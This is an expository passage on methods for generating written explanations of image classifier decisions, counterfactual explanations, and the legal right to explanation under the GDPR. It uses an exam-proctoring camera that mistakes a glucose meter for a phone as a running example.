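Even a camera that decides through named concepts produces only a table of scores and weights, which someone still has to turn into a letter the candidate can read. Supporters of written explanations want software to write that letter. They point out that people give, read and dispute reasons in sentences, without any training in image analysis. A sentence can also express things that a heatmap can't, such as a relation ("holding a phone below the desk") or an absence ("no other person was nearby").

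*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) suggests that sentences about visible evidence may be more useful to non-experts than an account of a network's filters. A stronger claim is that a sentence is the only explanation most affected people can use without help. That seems right for the candidate, who can't interpret attributions, although *Attentive Explanations* (2016) notes that people also explain their decisions by pointing.

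The value of such a sentence depends on the information available to the system that wrote it. A rationale generator writes a rationale, which is a text that gives reasons for a particular output. It receives the picture and the classifier's decision, and it has learned from human-written text what people tend to say about such pictures. A translator also receives the classifier's attributions or internal features and puts them into words. A self-explaining model both makes the decision and writes the reasons for it.

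### Learning from what people write

Hendricks and colleagues trained their rationale generator on 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five sentences that people had written about it. A classifier supplied the picture's features and the predicted species, and a language network then wrote a sentence word by word. Training had two goals. The sentence had to resemble what people had written about the picture, and a second network had to be able to guess the species from the sentence alone. The reward for the second goal was

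R = p(species | sentence)

The description "This is a white bird with grey wings" gets a low reward because it fits many species. Mentioning a western grebe's red eyes gets a higher reward because a Laysan albatross doesn't have red eyes.

Neither goal concerns why the classifier chose the species. If the classifier had recognised the grebe by the water around it, the generator could still have earned its reward by mentioning the red eye. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished introspection, which explains how a model determines its output, from justification, which explains why the output is consistent with the picture, and they explicitly chose justification. The people who wrote the training sentences had only described the birds, without giving reasons for a classification.

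In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected sentences that give reasons. They showed people 18,030 pictures of 397 activities, told them the correct activity and asked them to complete "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". Their model first predicts the activity. A second component then takes the picture and the prediction, computes a new map of relevant regions and uses it to write a sentence. *Attentive Explanations*, an earlier paper on the same model, reports that the model may use different evidence to justify a decision than it used to make it.

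Park and colleagues asked judges to compare the generated sentences with human ones, but only for pictures that the model had classified correctly. This leaves out misclassified pictures, for which an affected person most needs a true explanation. A generator is trained to write a good sentence in support of whatever label it receives, including a wrong one.

Later systems such as NLX-GPT merged the classifier and the language model into one network. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) object that models trained on human explanations often reproduce the annotators' biases instead of the evidence behind the prediction. An exam camera with a rationale generator could easily produce the letter about repeated glances at a phone, because people often mention glances when they explain why someone is cheating.

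### Describing a heatmap in words

The simplest translator works from a heatmap. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, black out the areas that the heatmap marks as unimportant. They show the rest of the picture, together with the predicted label, to a general-purpose vision-language model and ask how the visible objects relate to the label. Each pixel keeps a share *M* of its brightness:

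M = 1 / (1 + e^(α(β − v)))

Here *v* is the pixel's importance, from 0 to 1. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with an importance of 0.6 keeps 99 per cent of its brightness, and one with an importance of 0.2 keeps less than 1 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues read the texts for 200 pictures and accepted 86 per cent of those written by GPT-4o-mini and 79 per cent of those written by Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the models saw an ordinary colour overlay, which can hide details of an object, the researchers accepted 76 and 54 per cent respectively. They were judging their own system, and they mainly checked whether the texts were correct and matched the predicted object.

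In the exam hall, this translator would receive a picture of the candidate's hand with everything else blacked out. A capable vision-language model might write that she was holding a glucose meter. This would be true and would help her, but it wouldn't explain the flag, because the classifier had responded to the meter as if it were a phone. A weaker model might make the same mistake as the classifier and write "phone", which would be the right explanation only by coincidence.

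### TextCAM

*TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) translates the classifier's features into words before they are summed into a heatmap. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model that represents pictures and texts as points in the same space, with matching pairs close together. The method has four steps.

1. For each feature in the classifier's last layer, find the training pictures to which it responds most and least strongly.
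2. Convert these pictures into CLIP points and find the direction *p* that best separates the two groups. This direction stands for what the feature detects.
3. For the picture to be explained, multiply each direction by the feature's average response *a* and by the weight *w* that Grad-CAM or a similar method gives it, then add up the results: T = Σⱼ wⱼ aⱼ pⱼ.
4. Choose a few words from a prepared vocabulary whose CLIP points together come close to *T*.

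The last step looks for non-negative word weights ω that make the following sum as small as possible:

½‖T − Eω‖² + α‖ω‖₁ + β ωᵀGω

*E* contains the CLIP points of all the words, so the first term measures how far the chosen words are from *T*. The second term penalises long lists. The third term uses *G*, a table of similarities between words, to penalise near-synonyms.

TextCAM can separate the two accusations that Grad-CAM merged. In the four-cell example, a phone feature and a pen feature together produced the same heatmap as a single hand-signal feature. Both the phone and pen features had an average response of 1.5, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25 respectively, so TextCAM would compute 0.75 × p(phone) − 0.375 × p(pen). For the camera with the hand-signal feature, it would compute 0.625 × p(signal). These totals point in different directions even though the heatmaps are identical, so the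 closest words should differ too.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with artificial pictures of red and blue cubes and balls. They trained one classifier to recognise shape and another to recognise colour, both using the same underlying features. In an example with a blue cube, the two Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical, but TextCAM returned "cube" for the shape classifier and "blue" for the colour classifier. It chose the right word for all 100 test pictures with each classifier. But the vocabulary had only six words, so the result doesn't show how often TextCAM would find the right word among thousands.

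A second test used a vocabulary of 590 words for colours, shapes and textures. TextCAM returned mostly shape words for networks trained on sketches and more colour words for those trained on clip art. This is expected, since sketches contain little colour, but the test measured averages over many pictures, not the accuracy of any single explanation.

The researchers also improved a shape classifier that had learned to rely on colour. When they switched off 175 of its 2,048 features, its accuracy on colour-balanced pictures rose from 76 to 84 per cent, and TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes. This suggests that the words reflect what the classifier uses. The gain in accuracy is weaker evidence for TextCAM, because a separate colour detector chose which features to switch off. Zhao and colleagues say that the method improves human understanding, but none of these experiments tested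 that with readers.

### Translating decision-critical features

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's method, TEXTER, also starts from the classifier's features but keeps only the six that contributed most to the score, which it finds using integrated gradients. It then generates a concept image, an artificial picture that activates these features as strongly as possible. A linear formula converts the classifier's features for the concept image into a CLIP point, and TEXTER returns the phrases closest to that point.

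For a picture of a cat lying among cushions, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an older method, Text-To-Concept, returned "cushions" because it translated all the features of the original picture.

The phrases come from a list of 130 for each prediction. A language model writes 100 of them from the label alone, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the label and the picture. The researchers call the method "zero-shot" because no one has to write explanations for training.

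The first test was whether the concept images preserved what the classifier had used. ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, gave 92 per cent of the concept images the same label as the original pictures. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, did so for only 11 per cent, but this rose to 99 per cent when a sparse autoencoder separated the features first.

Tests of the phrases themselves gave less clear results. The table shows them for ResNet-50.

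| Test | Random phrases from the list | Text-To-Concept | TEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with TEXTER's concept image (higher is better) | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.238 |
| Match with the original picture (higher is better) | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.311 |
| Class score as the named regions are added to a blank picture (higher is better) | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 |
| Class score as the named regions are removed (lower is better) | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |

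TEXTER does best in the first row, but that row uses TEXTER's own concept images as the standard of comparison. Text-To-Concept does best in the second row, where describing the scene raises the score. The last two rows are the most relevant because they measure the effect on the classifier, and TEXTER leads in them by a small margin. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase can fit the picture without reflecting the evidence the classifier used.

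The same researchers then measured the effect of a phrase more directly. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, introduced FaithTrace. For each phrase *t*, it finds the small change in the classifier's features that would move them most directly towards the phrase in CLIP space. It then calculates how much that change would raise the score:

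influence(t) = ∇g(z) · v(t)

Here *z* is the list of feature values, *g* turns them into the class score, and *v(t)* is the direction of the change, with length 1. The formula has the same form as TCAV's, but the direction comes from a phrase instead of a set of example pictures.

By this measure, TEXTER's first choice of phrase would have lowered the score in 25 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the classifier. For FaithTrace, the range was 0.7 to 4.2 per cent. FaithTrace has an advantage because it chooses phrases by the same measure. Like TCAV, it measures how sensitive the score is to a concept, not how much the concept contributed to it.

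For a picture of a bee-eater, the older methods produced phrases such as "distinctive chirping sound", which a photograph can't show. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace returned "wetland habitat", and most of the training pictures of that heron did show wetlands. A developer could use this phrase to find the fault.

Both methods can return only phrases on the list. A language model asked for typical signs of prohibited behaviour in an exam would probably list phones, notes and whispering, but not reflections on a desk. If the camera responded to a reflection, the translator would have to return some other phrase, and most of the available ones would be accusations.

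### From neurons to full sentences

TEXTER and FaithTrace return phrases, which someone still has to assemble into an explanation. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) produce whole paragraphs. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to select the ten features that contributed most to a decision. A naming program describes each feature from the training pictures that activate it, and another step records where the feature responded on a three-by-three grid. GPT-4 then turns this structured record into text.

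In one test, people covered the parts of a picture that its written explanation named, up to half of the picture's area. This changed the classifier's prediction for 88 per cent of pictures, compared with 50 and 60 per cent for two methods that don't trace the classifier's features. In another test, people read each explanation and chose up to five features to switch off. This changed the prediction in 66 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent for the other methods. The classifier was small and identified only 41 per cent of pictures correctly, so its predictions may have been easier to change than those of a more accurate one.

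The last step, in which GPT-4 writes the text, introduced further errors. Readers found that 8 per cent of the texts included information that wasn't in the record and 44 per cent left information out. Wojciechowski and colleagues had told GPT-4 to summarise, so some omissions were intended. But an omitted feature might be the one the exam candidate could rebut.

The feature names can also be odd. According to one text, the classifier recognised a lakeside partly because it "noticed volcanoes and mountains". The record may be correct about which feature responded, but "volcanoes" is only the naming program's summary of other pictures that activated that feature.

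### Prose from attribution values

When a model's inputs or concepts already have names, a language model can write an explanation directly from a table of attributions. This wouldn't work with attributions for three million pixels, but it would suit an exam camera with a concept bottleneck. An explanation about the candidate that mentioned only "phone in hand" and "gaze away" would cover 98 per cent of the total attribution for the three concepts.

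Such a text is fairly easy to check because it has a definite source. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one language model writes the text from a table of SHAP values and another extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from that text. The system then compares the extracted details with the table. If the text describes a feature as raising the prediction when the feature lowered it, the system prompts the first model to correct the mistake.

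Such mistakes may follow a pattern. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that language models may reverse the sign of a contribution that seems counterintuitive, and may do so more often for some groups of people than for others. In its experiments, the prediction model never received protected attributes such as sex, so any mention of them in a text must have come from the language model. Similarly, if the university gave the language model the candidate's file as well as the table, the letter might connect the flag with her diabetes, although the camera had no information about her condition.

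These checks compare the text with the table, not with the model, so a text that matches the table will repeat any misleading attributions or wrongly named concepts in it.

### Reading a network's internal values as text

Another group of methods, developed for language models, uses neither a fixed vocabulary nor a table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, describes these methods as particularly accessible because they put a network's internal values, or activations, directly into natural language.

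In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, one language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, training makes the following error as small as possible:

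error = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the description and *R(z)* is the rebuilt activation. If the description leaves out something important, the second model can't restore it and the error grows. The trained systems recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The researchers also tested whether a description was connected to what the model did next. The activations of Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of a line of verse appeared to contain a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted other words to match. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

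The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description could name a king whom the text never mentions. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. A different training method, which accounts for the range of activations that could fit a description, kept the descriptions useful while adding fewer unsupported details.

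The describing model doesn't have to be a copy of the model it describes. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) connects one shared language model to several others through small adapters. Something similar might eventually work for image classifiers, but these experiments used language models. An accurate description would cover everything the activation contains, including details that didn't affect the decision. For the exam camera, it might mention the candidate's jumper and the clock on the wall as well as the phone.

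### Models that decide and explain

General-purpose vision-language models can also replace the classifier. A university could give one the exam rules and a video frame and ask it whether to flag the candidate and why. Its answer could cite a specific rule, and the candidate or an invigilator could ask follow-up questions. This would be the most convenient system for everyone involved, and it would need neither a list of concepts nor a separate translator.

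These models write text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so the written reasons can influence the decision only if they come first. Even then, the model may make little use of them. Experiments can measure how much the reasons influence the decision, but the answer itself doesn't show it.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the concern that vision-language models often rely more on text than on the picture and may invent what they describe. The method calculates which regions of the picture contributed to the model's words. During training, the model receives a higher reward when these regions overlap with boxes that people drew around the relevant evidence. Gong, Hu and colleagues report that this training improved both the faithfulness of the reasoning and task performance.

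This training encourages the model to use the part of the picture that people would use, which should make it less likely to rely on a reflection at the edge of a desk. It doesn't ensure that the model correctly names what that part shows. If people had boxed the candidate's hand, a model that used that region could earn the full overlap reward whether it wrote "phone" or "glucose meter".

### Reports on medical images

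Radiologists already report their conclusions in writing, so text is a natural form of explanation for the X-ray classifier. A written explanation might describe a visible lung edge at the upper left, no lung markings beyond it, and a chest drain in place. The doctor could check each detail against the X-ray.

A radiology report describes the patient, but an explanation has to describe how the classifier reached its score. A generator trained on old reports would mention the lung's edge because radiologists usually do when they diagnose a collapsed lung. If the classifier had responded to the chest drain instead, the report could be medically correct and still mislead the doctor about why the score was high.

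The text would be better if it listed the findings in the image first and then, separately, what influenced the score. The second part might include, for instance, that the score fell from 0.90 to 0.30 when software removed the drain from the picture. A doctor who read both parts would know that the lung may well have collapsed but that the score is poor evidence of it.

*NEURON* (2026) turns SHAP values for clinical predictions into prose. Over 30 runs, the texts covered 94 per cent of the total attribution on average. They scored 0.81 on a combined measure of how well an explanation suits human readers, against 0.56 for the SHAP values alone. The factors behind these predictions already have names, but an X-ray classifier would first need a reliable way of naming its features.

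### Four letters to the candidate

The table gives a sentence that each kind of writer could produce about the candidate. The translator appears twice, once for a camera with unnamed features and once for a camera with a concept bottleneck.

| Writer | Possible sentence | Words based on the classifier's computation | Words the writer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale generator | "The candidate is cheating because she keeps looking down at a phone." | "cheating", which restates the flag | "because she keeps looking down at a phone" |
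| Translator of features | "The camera detected a phone at the lower right, where the candidate was hiding it." | "phone", as the closest available word, and "at the lower right" | "where the candidate was hiding it" |
| Translator of concept scores | "The main reason was a phone in her hand, followed by looking away, which suggests that she was reading messages." | Both concepts and their order | "which suggests that she was reading messages" |
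| Self-explaining model | "Flagged, because she is holding a phone below the desk." | "Flagged" | The rest, which may or may not have influenced the decision |

All four sentences contain the word "phone", and the candidate couldn't tell from reading them how much evidence there was for it. In the first, the word reflects what people usually write about cheating. In the second, it is the nearest match for features that raised the score. In the third, it names a concept the camera was built to score, and in the fourth its origin is unknown.

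The invented endings could do more harm than the word "phone", because she can show the invigilator her meter but would struggle to prove that she wasn't hiding it or reading messages. Before sending her any of these sentences, a university should at least remove the words in the last column or say where they came from.

### Tying phrases to regions and features

Hendricks and several colleagues recognised early that their generator mentioned features that were typical of a species but weren't in the picture. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a "phrase-critic". The generator writes 100 possible sentences, and a program extracts phrases such as "red beak" from them. A localisation model draws a box around the best match for each phrase, and the critic scores how well the whole sentence fits the picture. The system then chooses the highest-scoring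 sentence among those that are fluent enough.

To train the critic, the researchers paired correct sentences with altered ones, for example by changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak". The penalty for each pair was

penalty = max(0, score of the false sentence − score of the true sentence + 1)

so it disappeared only when the true sentence scored at least one point higher. In an evaluation on 2,000 pictures, people judged every phrase correct in about 60 per cent of the chosen sentences, compared with about 52 per cent without the critic. One remaining error concerned a bird with a black beak that was holding a red fruit. The system described the beak as red.

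The critic can also produce a kind of counterfactual. It searches for a typical feature of another species that fits the picture badly and generates an explanation, for example that a cardinal isn't a scarlet tanager because it doesn't have black wings. This explanation gives a real difference between the two species, but nobody has edited the picture to give the cardinal black wings and run the classifier again to see whether its output changes.

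Checking phrases against the picture can remove the true explanation. An accurate critic would find no phone in the candidate's hand and reject any sentence containing "phone". But the camera had mistakenly detected one, and she needs to know that.

The provider should therefore tie each phrase to the classifier's features as well as to a region. TextCAM can do this by dividing the features into groups, one for each chosen word, and drawing a separate heatmap for each group. For a picture of an egret, the maps for "feathered" and "long-necked" showed different parts of the bird. The candidate's letter could show the map for "phone" next to the critic's description of the same region, "small electronic device, probably not a phone".

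### Templates and stated uncertainty

Templates prevent a writer from inventing details. Many early explanation systems filled in fixed sentences, and the exam camera's provider could do the same:

"The system gave this frame a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.80. The concept 'phone in hand' contributed the most, adding 2.28 points to the total before conversion. If this concept is set to zero, the score is 0.51."

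Every number comes from the bottleneck's calculation, and the template can't include hidden phones or messages. The text is stiff and the reader may need help with "points", but the university could add a plain introduction written and checked by a person. A template can't correct a wrong concept name or include a reason that its author didn't anticipate. Templates suit a camera with a few tested concepts better than one with thousands of unnamed features.

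A written explanation should also state how certain it is, because a fluent sentence sounds equally confident whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. Yamauchi and colleagues treat it as a warning when the classifier no longer recognises a concept image. They also note that uniformly low similarities between the features and the available phrases can mean that the right phrase is missing from the list. Comparing two methods also helps. Ferrando and colleagues found that names based on example pictures were better when their blank-picture method had independently produced a similar name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in descriptions of activations were more likely to be true when they were repeated at several neighbouring positions in a text.

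Suppose "phone" was the closest phrase for the candidate's frame, with a similarity of 0.31, and "calculator" was next with 0.30. A translator that gave only the closest phrase would return "phone". A more accurate explanation would be that the camera had responded to a small electronic device, most likely a phone or a calculator. This is less specific, but it would prompt the invigilator to ask what the object was.

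### Checking the words by altering the image

A provider can test a sentence by changing what it describes in the image and running the classifier again. Covering a region is the easiest method, but it doesn't test individual words very well. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "snake body" and "scaly texture" refer to almost the same pixels, so masking either one has nearly the same effect. Similarly, a black rectangle over the candidate's hand would remove the meter, its lit screen and any hand signal at once, so any of the three could explain a lower score.

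More specific edits can distinguish between the possible explanations. The provider could replace the meter with a pen while leaving her fingers in place, darken only the screen, or keep the meter and change the position of her hand. If the score fell after the first two edits but not after the third, that would support "a device with a lit screen" over "a hand signal". To test the word "phone", the provider would also have to insert real phones, calculators and other meters and compare the scores. If they all raised the score equally, "phone" would be too specific a name for what the camera detects.

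The letter could report the result in plain language: "When we replaced the object in your hand with a pen, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.62, which is below the threshold." Every part of this sentence describes something the provider did or measured, and an expert with access to the camera could repeat the test. The provider would have to run such tests for each disputed flag, since an edit that lowers one candidate's score may have little effect on another's.

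## The case for contesting decisions without explaining the model

The camera's provider doesn't have to understand the camera's features to tell the candidate that replacing her meter with a pen lowered her score. Some researchers think that statements like this, or evidence that has even less to do with the model, would serve people better than post-hoc explanations. They argue that people mainly need to know what would have changed the outcome, that testing a system protects them more than explaining it, or that organisations can't be trusted to explain decisions they want to defend.

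### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, say an explanation should help the affected person understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that counterfactuals can do all three without describing the model's internal logic. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have approved it if her income had been £45,000.

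Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. In training, the computer keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. Here, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the data *x* until the model *f* gives the desired result *y′*:

minimise over x′: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the altered data *x′* don't produce the desired result, and the second is large if they differ a lot from the original. The computer raises λ step by step until the result is close enough to *y′*. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

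d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies in the data. A change in a feature that varies widely therefore counts for less. This distance also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance matters a lot. In one experiment, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With a simple squared distance, the proposed earlier grade average was 8.4 for one student and −1.6 for another. After the researchers adjusted the distance for how much each feature varied, the proposals were 2.9 and 3.5.

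Even among plausible counterfactuals, which one is closest depends on how distance is measured. The exam camera with a concept bottleneck gave the candidate a total of 2.31, which has to fall by about 0.92 to get below the threshold. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the closest counterfactual only lowers "phone in hand", from 0.95 to 0.56. Suppose that "phone in hand" typically varies by 0.05 between candidates and "gaze away" by 0.20. The distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend divides each change by that concept's typical variation, so a closer counterfactual lowers "gaze away" from 0.70 to 0 and "phone in hand" only to 0.91. The candidate would concentrate on the phone in the first case and on her gaze in the second, although the camera, the frame and the score are the same.

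### Counterfactual images

A direct search over pixels usually fails because it tends to find tiny changes, spread over the whole picture, that alter the model's output but are hard for a person to see. Researchers call these adversarial perturbations and use them to attack classifiers. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say that a counterfactual has to come from a possible world as well as a close one, and that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images.

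Generative models, which produce realistic pictures, offer a way around this. In one common design, a generator *G* turns a list of numbers *z*, called a code, into a picture. The computer first finds a code that reproduces the candidate's frame, then searches among codes instead of pixels:

minimise over z′: λ(f(G(z′)) − y′)² + d(z, z′)

The generator has learned to produce pictures like those in its training data, so it is more likely to change the object in her hand than to add invisible noise. Diffusion models, a newer type of generator, can do something similar by adding noise to the frame and then removing it in small steps, using the classifier's gradient to steer each step towards a lower score.

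The candidate would receive her own frame and a copy altered to show her holding a pen instead of the meter, each with its score. Comparing the two would show her that the object in her hand was decisive, but not what the system had classified it as, because the change would also lower the score if the system had detected a calculator or a smartwatch.

The generator may also change several things at once. If people holding pens in its training pictures usually look down at their paper, it might lower her gaze when it replaces the meter, and she couldn't tell which change had lowered the score. The provider would have to restrict the edit to one object or list every visible difference.

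An altered picture could also expose discrimination, for instance if the search lowered the score by removing a candidate's headscarf. In the law school data, the counterfactuals changed the race of black students but not of white students, which showed that race affected the network's predictions. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a characteristic unchanged doesn't show that it was irrelevant, because each counterfactual covers only some of the facts on which a decision depends.

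### Too many counterfactuals, and some that nobody can use

The main objection is that a decision has many counterfactuals and someone has to choose among them. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues counted them for a German credit dataset with only 20 features and found more than 100 for every person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another with similar accuracy. A photograph can change in far more ways than a credit file. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which helps, but the organisation still decides which ones to include.

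Wachter and colleagues also concede that a counterfactual may concern a correct fact that the person can't change. A rejected applicant, for example, can't become younger. The candidate's exam is over, and she will still need her meter at the next one, so "don't hold a small device" would be bad advice.

This objection is weaker when someone wants to contest a decision rather than reapply. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, and a counterfactual shows that person which one to check. Even if the candidate can't change the object in her hand, knowing that the flag depended on it lets her bring the meter and her permit to the hearing.

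### Testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, take a similar view of medical AI. They argue that current explanation techniques fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve the goals people associate with explanations. Internal validation tests a model on data held back from its original source, and external validation uses data from elsewhere, such as other hospitals. They also caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, describes the related view that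 health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about fully understanding how the source produced it.

The argument is persuasive for the X-ray classifier. Another scan can confirm whether a lung had collapsed, so a hospital can count the classifier's errors. The argument is much harder to apply to the exam camera, because often nobody finds out whether a flagged candidate cheated. If the provider treated every annulled paper as a confirmed case, it would be testing the camera partly against the camera's own flags.

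Validation can also miss shortcuts. HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* quotes a study by Lee and co-authors, who found signs of shortcuts in both a model trained at one site and a model trained at several. They warn that the same shortcut may work on internal and external data, so external testing alone may not reveal it. For example, a classifier that responds to chest drains could pass the test at every hospital that uses them.

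Even a good test doesn't settle one person's complaint. Suppose the provider reports that the camera flags 2 per cent of honest candidates, or 20 out of 990. Those 20 could include 8 of the 10 candidates who use glucose meters and 12 of the other 980. The university could then truthfully quote the 2 per cent figure to a candidate who uses a glucose meter and whose risk of a false flag was 80 per cent.

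If the provider broke the results down by device, they would show that a flag is almost worthless as evidence against someone holding a meter. But she would still need to know that the university was accusing her of holding a phone to tell which part of the test report mattered.

Ghassemi and colleagues wrote about medicine, and their advice does not imply that a university could answer a complaint with a test certificate.

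### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want it to work, so the company has every reason to provide helpful explanations. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has an interest in giving one that she can't contest.

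The bank doesn't have to lie, because it has many defensible explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result:

- **The method.** Four explanation methods, applied to the same person and the same model, produced markedly different accounts of which features mattered.
- **Its settings.** A counterfactual, for example, depends on the distance.
- **The model.** Two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions for diabetes patients, yet the explanations could differ even when the prediction was the same.
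- **The reference data.** Some methods compare a person with a set of other people. In an artificial example with two groups, switching the comparison from the person's own group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

The same choices exist for images. The exam camera's provider could produce ten heatmaps of the disputed frame, using different methods and ways of filling in missing regions. If nine highlighted the edge of the desk and one highlighted the candidate's hand, the university would be tempted to send her the one with the hand.

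Bordt and colleagues also question whether explanations build trust. People come to trust an expert whose explanations prove right over time, and the expert has a reputation to lose. A candidate whose paper the university annuls may ask for an explanation only once, so the university risks less by giving her a bad one.

Bordt and colleagues call explanations redundant once an outside examiner can query the system. To check whether an explanation matches the system, she must be able to send the system inputs and see the outputs. With that access, she can ignore the explanation and test the system for whatever worries her, for example by submitting pictures of the same candidates with and without headscarves.

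That conclusion is too strong for the exam candidate, who has no such access. Even if an examiner found that the camera treats headscarves fairly, she wouldn't know why it flagged her. All the experiments used tables of data, and the paper predates both Article 86 and the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to post-hoc explanations. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that has tested this in an adversarial setting.

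### Fixed methods, logs and outside audits

One reply is that the provider could announce before the exam which explanation method, settings and reference pictures it will use, and then apply them to every flag. Bordt and colleagues would object that no method is objectively right, and that the provider could still pick a model whose explanations happen to be convenient. But choosing in advance would stop the provider from tailoring the explanation to the person who complains.

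Logs make it harder to misrepresent later how a decision was made. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, although the Digital Omnibus postponed this duty. A useful log would contain the frame, the model version, the score, the standard heatmap, and the times when the invigilator opened and confirmed the flag. If he confirmed it two seconds after opening it, the candidate could argue that nobody had really reviewed it.

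Outside auditors can test what a log can't show, such as whether the camera confuses meters with phones. Bordt and colleagues favour this kind of examination but warn that it takes considerable staff and money, and that a large system may be very difficult to examine even with its source code and training data. A full audit for every disputed exam would be unrealistic. An auditor could instead test the camera once a year and publish its error rates for different devices, and individual candidates could rely on those results.

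The adversarial argument also applies much less to claims about what happened in the room. The candidate can check "You were holding a phone at 10.42" against the footage, whatever the university's motives, whereas only someone with access to the model can check "The phone features supplied 69 per cent of the total".

### What regulators and courts have looked at

Real disputes have often depended on the procedure around the model. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, review cases from courts and data protection authorities across the EU to examine when the GDPR right to an explanation applies, what an explanation must contain and how to balance the right against other interests. According to Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, they found that national courts disagreed about whether the right to information on a system's logic exists only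 for decisions covered by Article 22. The cases were more consistent in requiring an explanation to concern the specific decision and enable the person to contest it. Selective disclosure to protect trade secrets could still leave people unable to look for bias or errors.

Mike discusses a case much like that of the exam hall. In 2021 the Portuguese data protection authority assessed a university's plan to use proctoring software, which would analyse students through their webcams and calculate how likely they were to be cheating. The university argued that its professors would make the decisions. The authority rejected this argument because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and might therefore routinely confirm them. It could reach that conclusion without finding out how the software calculated the scores.

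The longest series of cases concerns drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. EU Law Analysis (2021) reported that a court in Amsterdam had issued the first order under the GDPR to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. The 2021 order required Ola to explain its automatic deductions from drivers' earnings. But the court denied information about the algorithm to drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app, because it found that Uber's decisions weren't fully automated.

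The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that result in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* describes how Uber notified drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, which cost them much of their income. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, the judges found that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". In the related case against Ola, WageIndicator notes, the drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", which is much like the candidate's 0.91.

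The drivers did not all get their explanations immediately after winning. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that by October 2023 Uber had not complied with the ruling for two drivers. A court ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* adds that the court considered the explanation given to a third driver sufficient, which suggests Uber could meet the standard.

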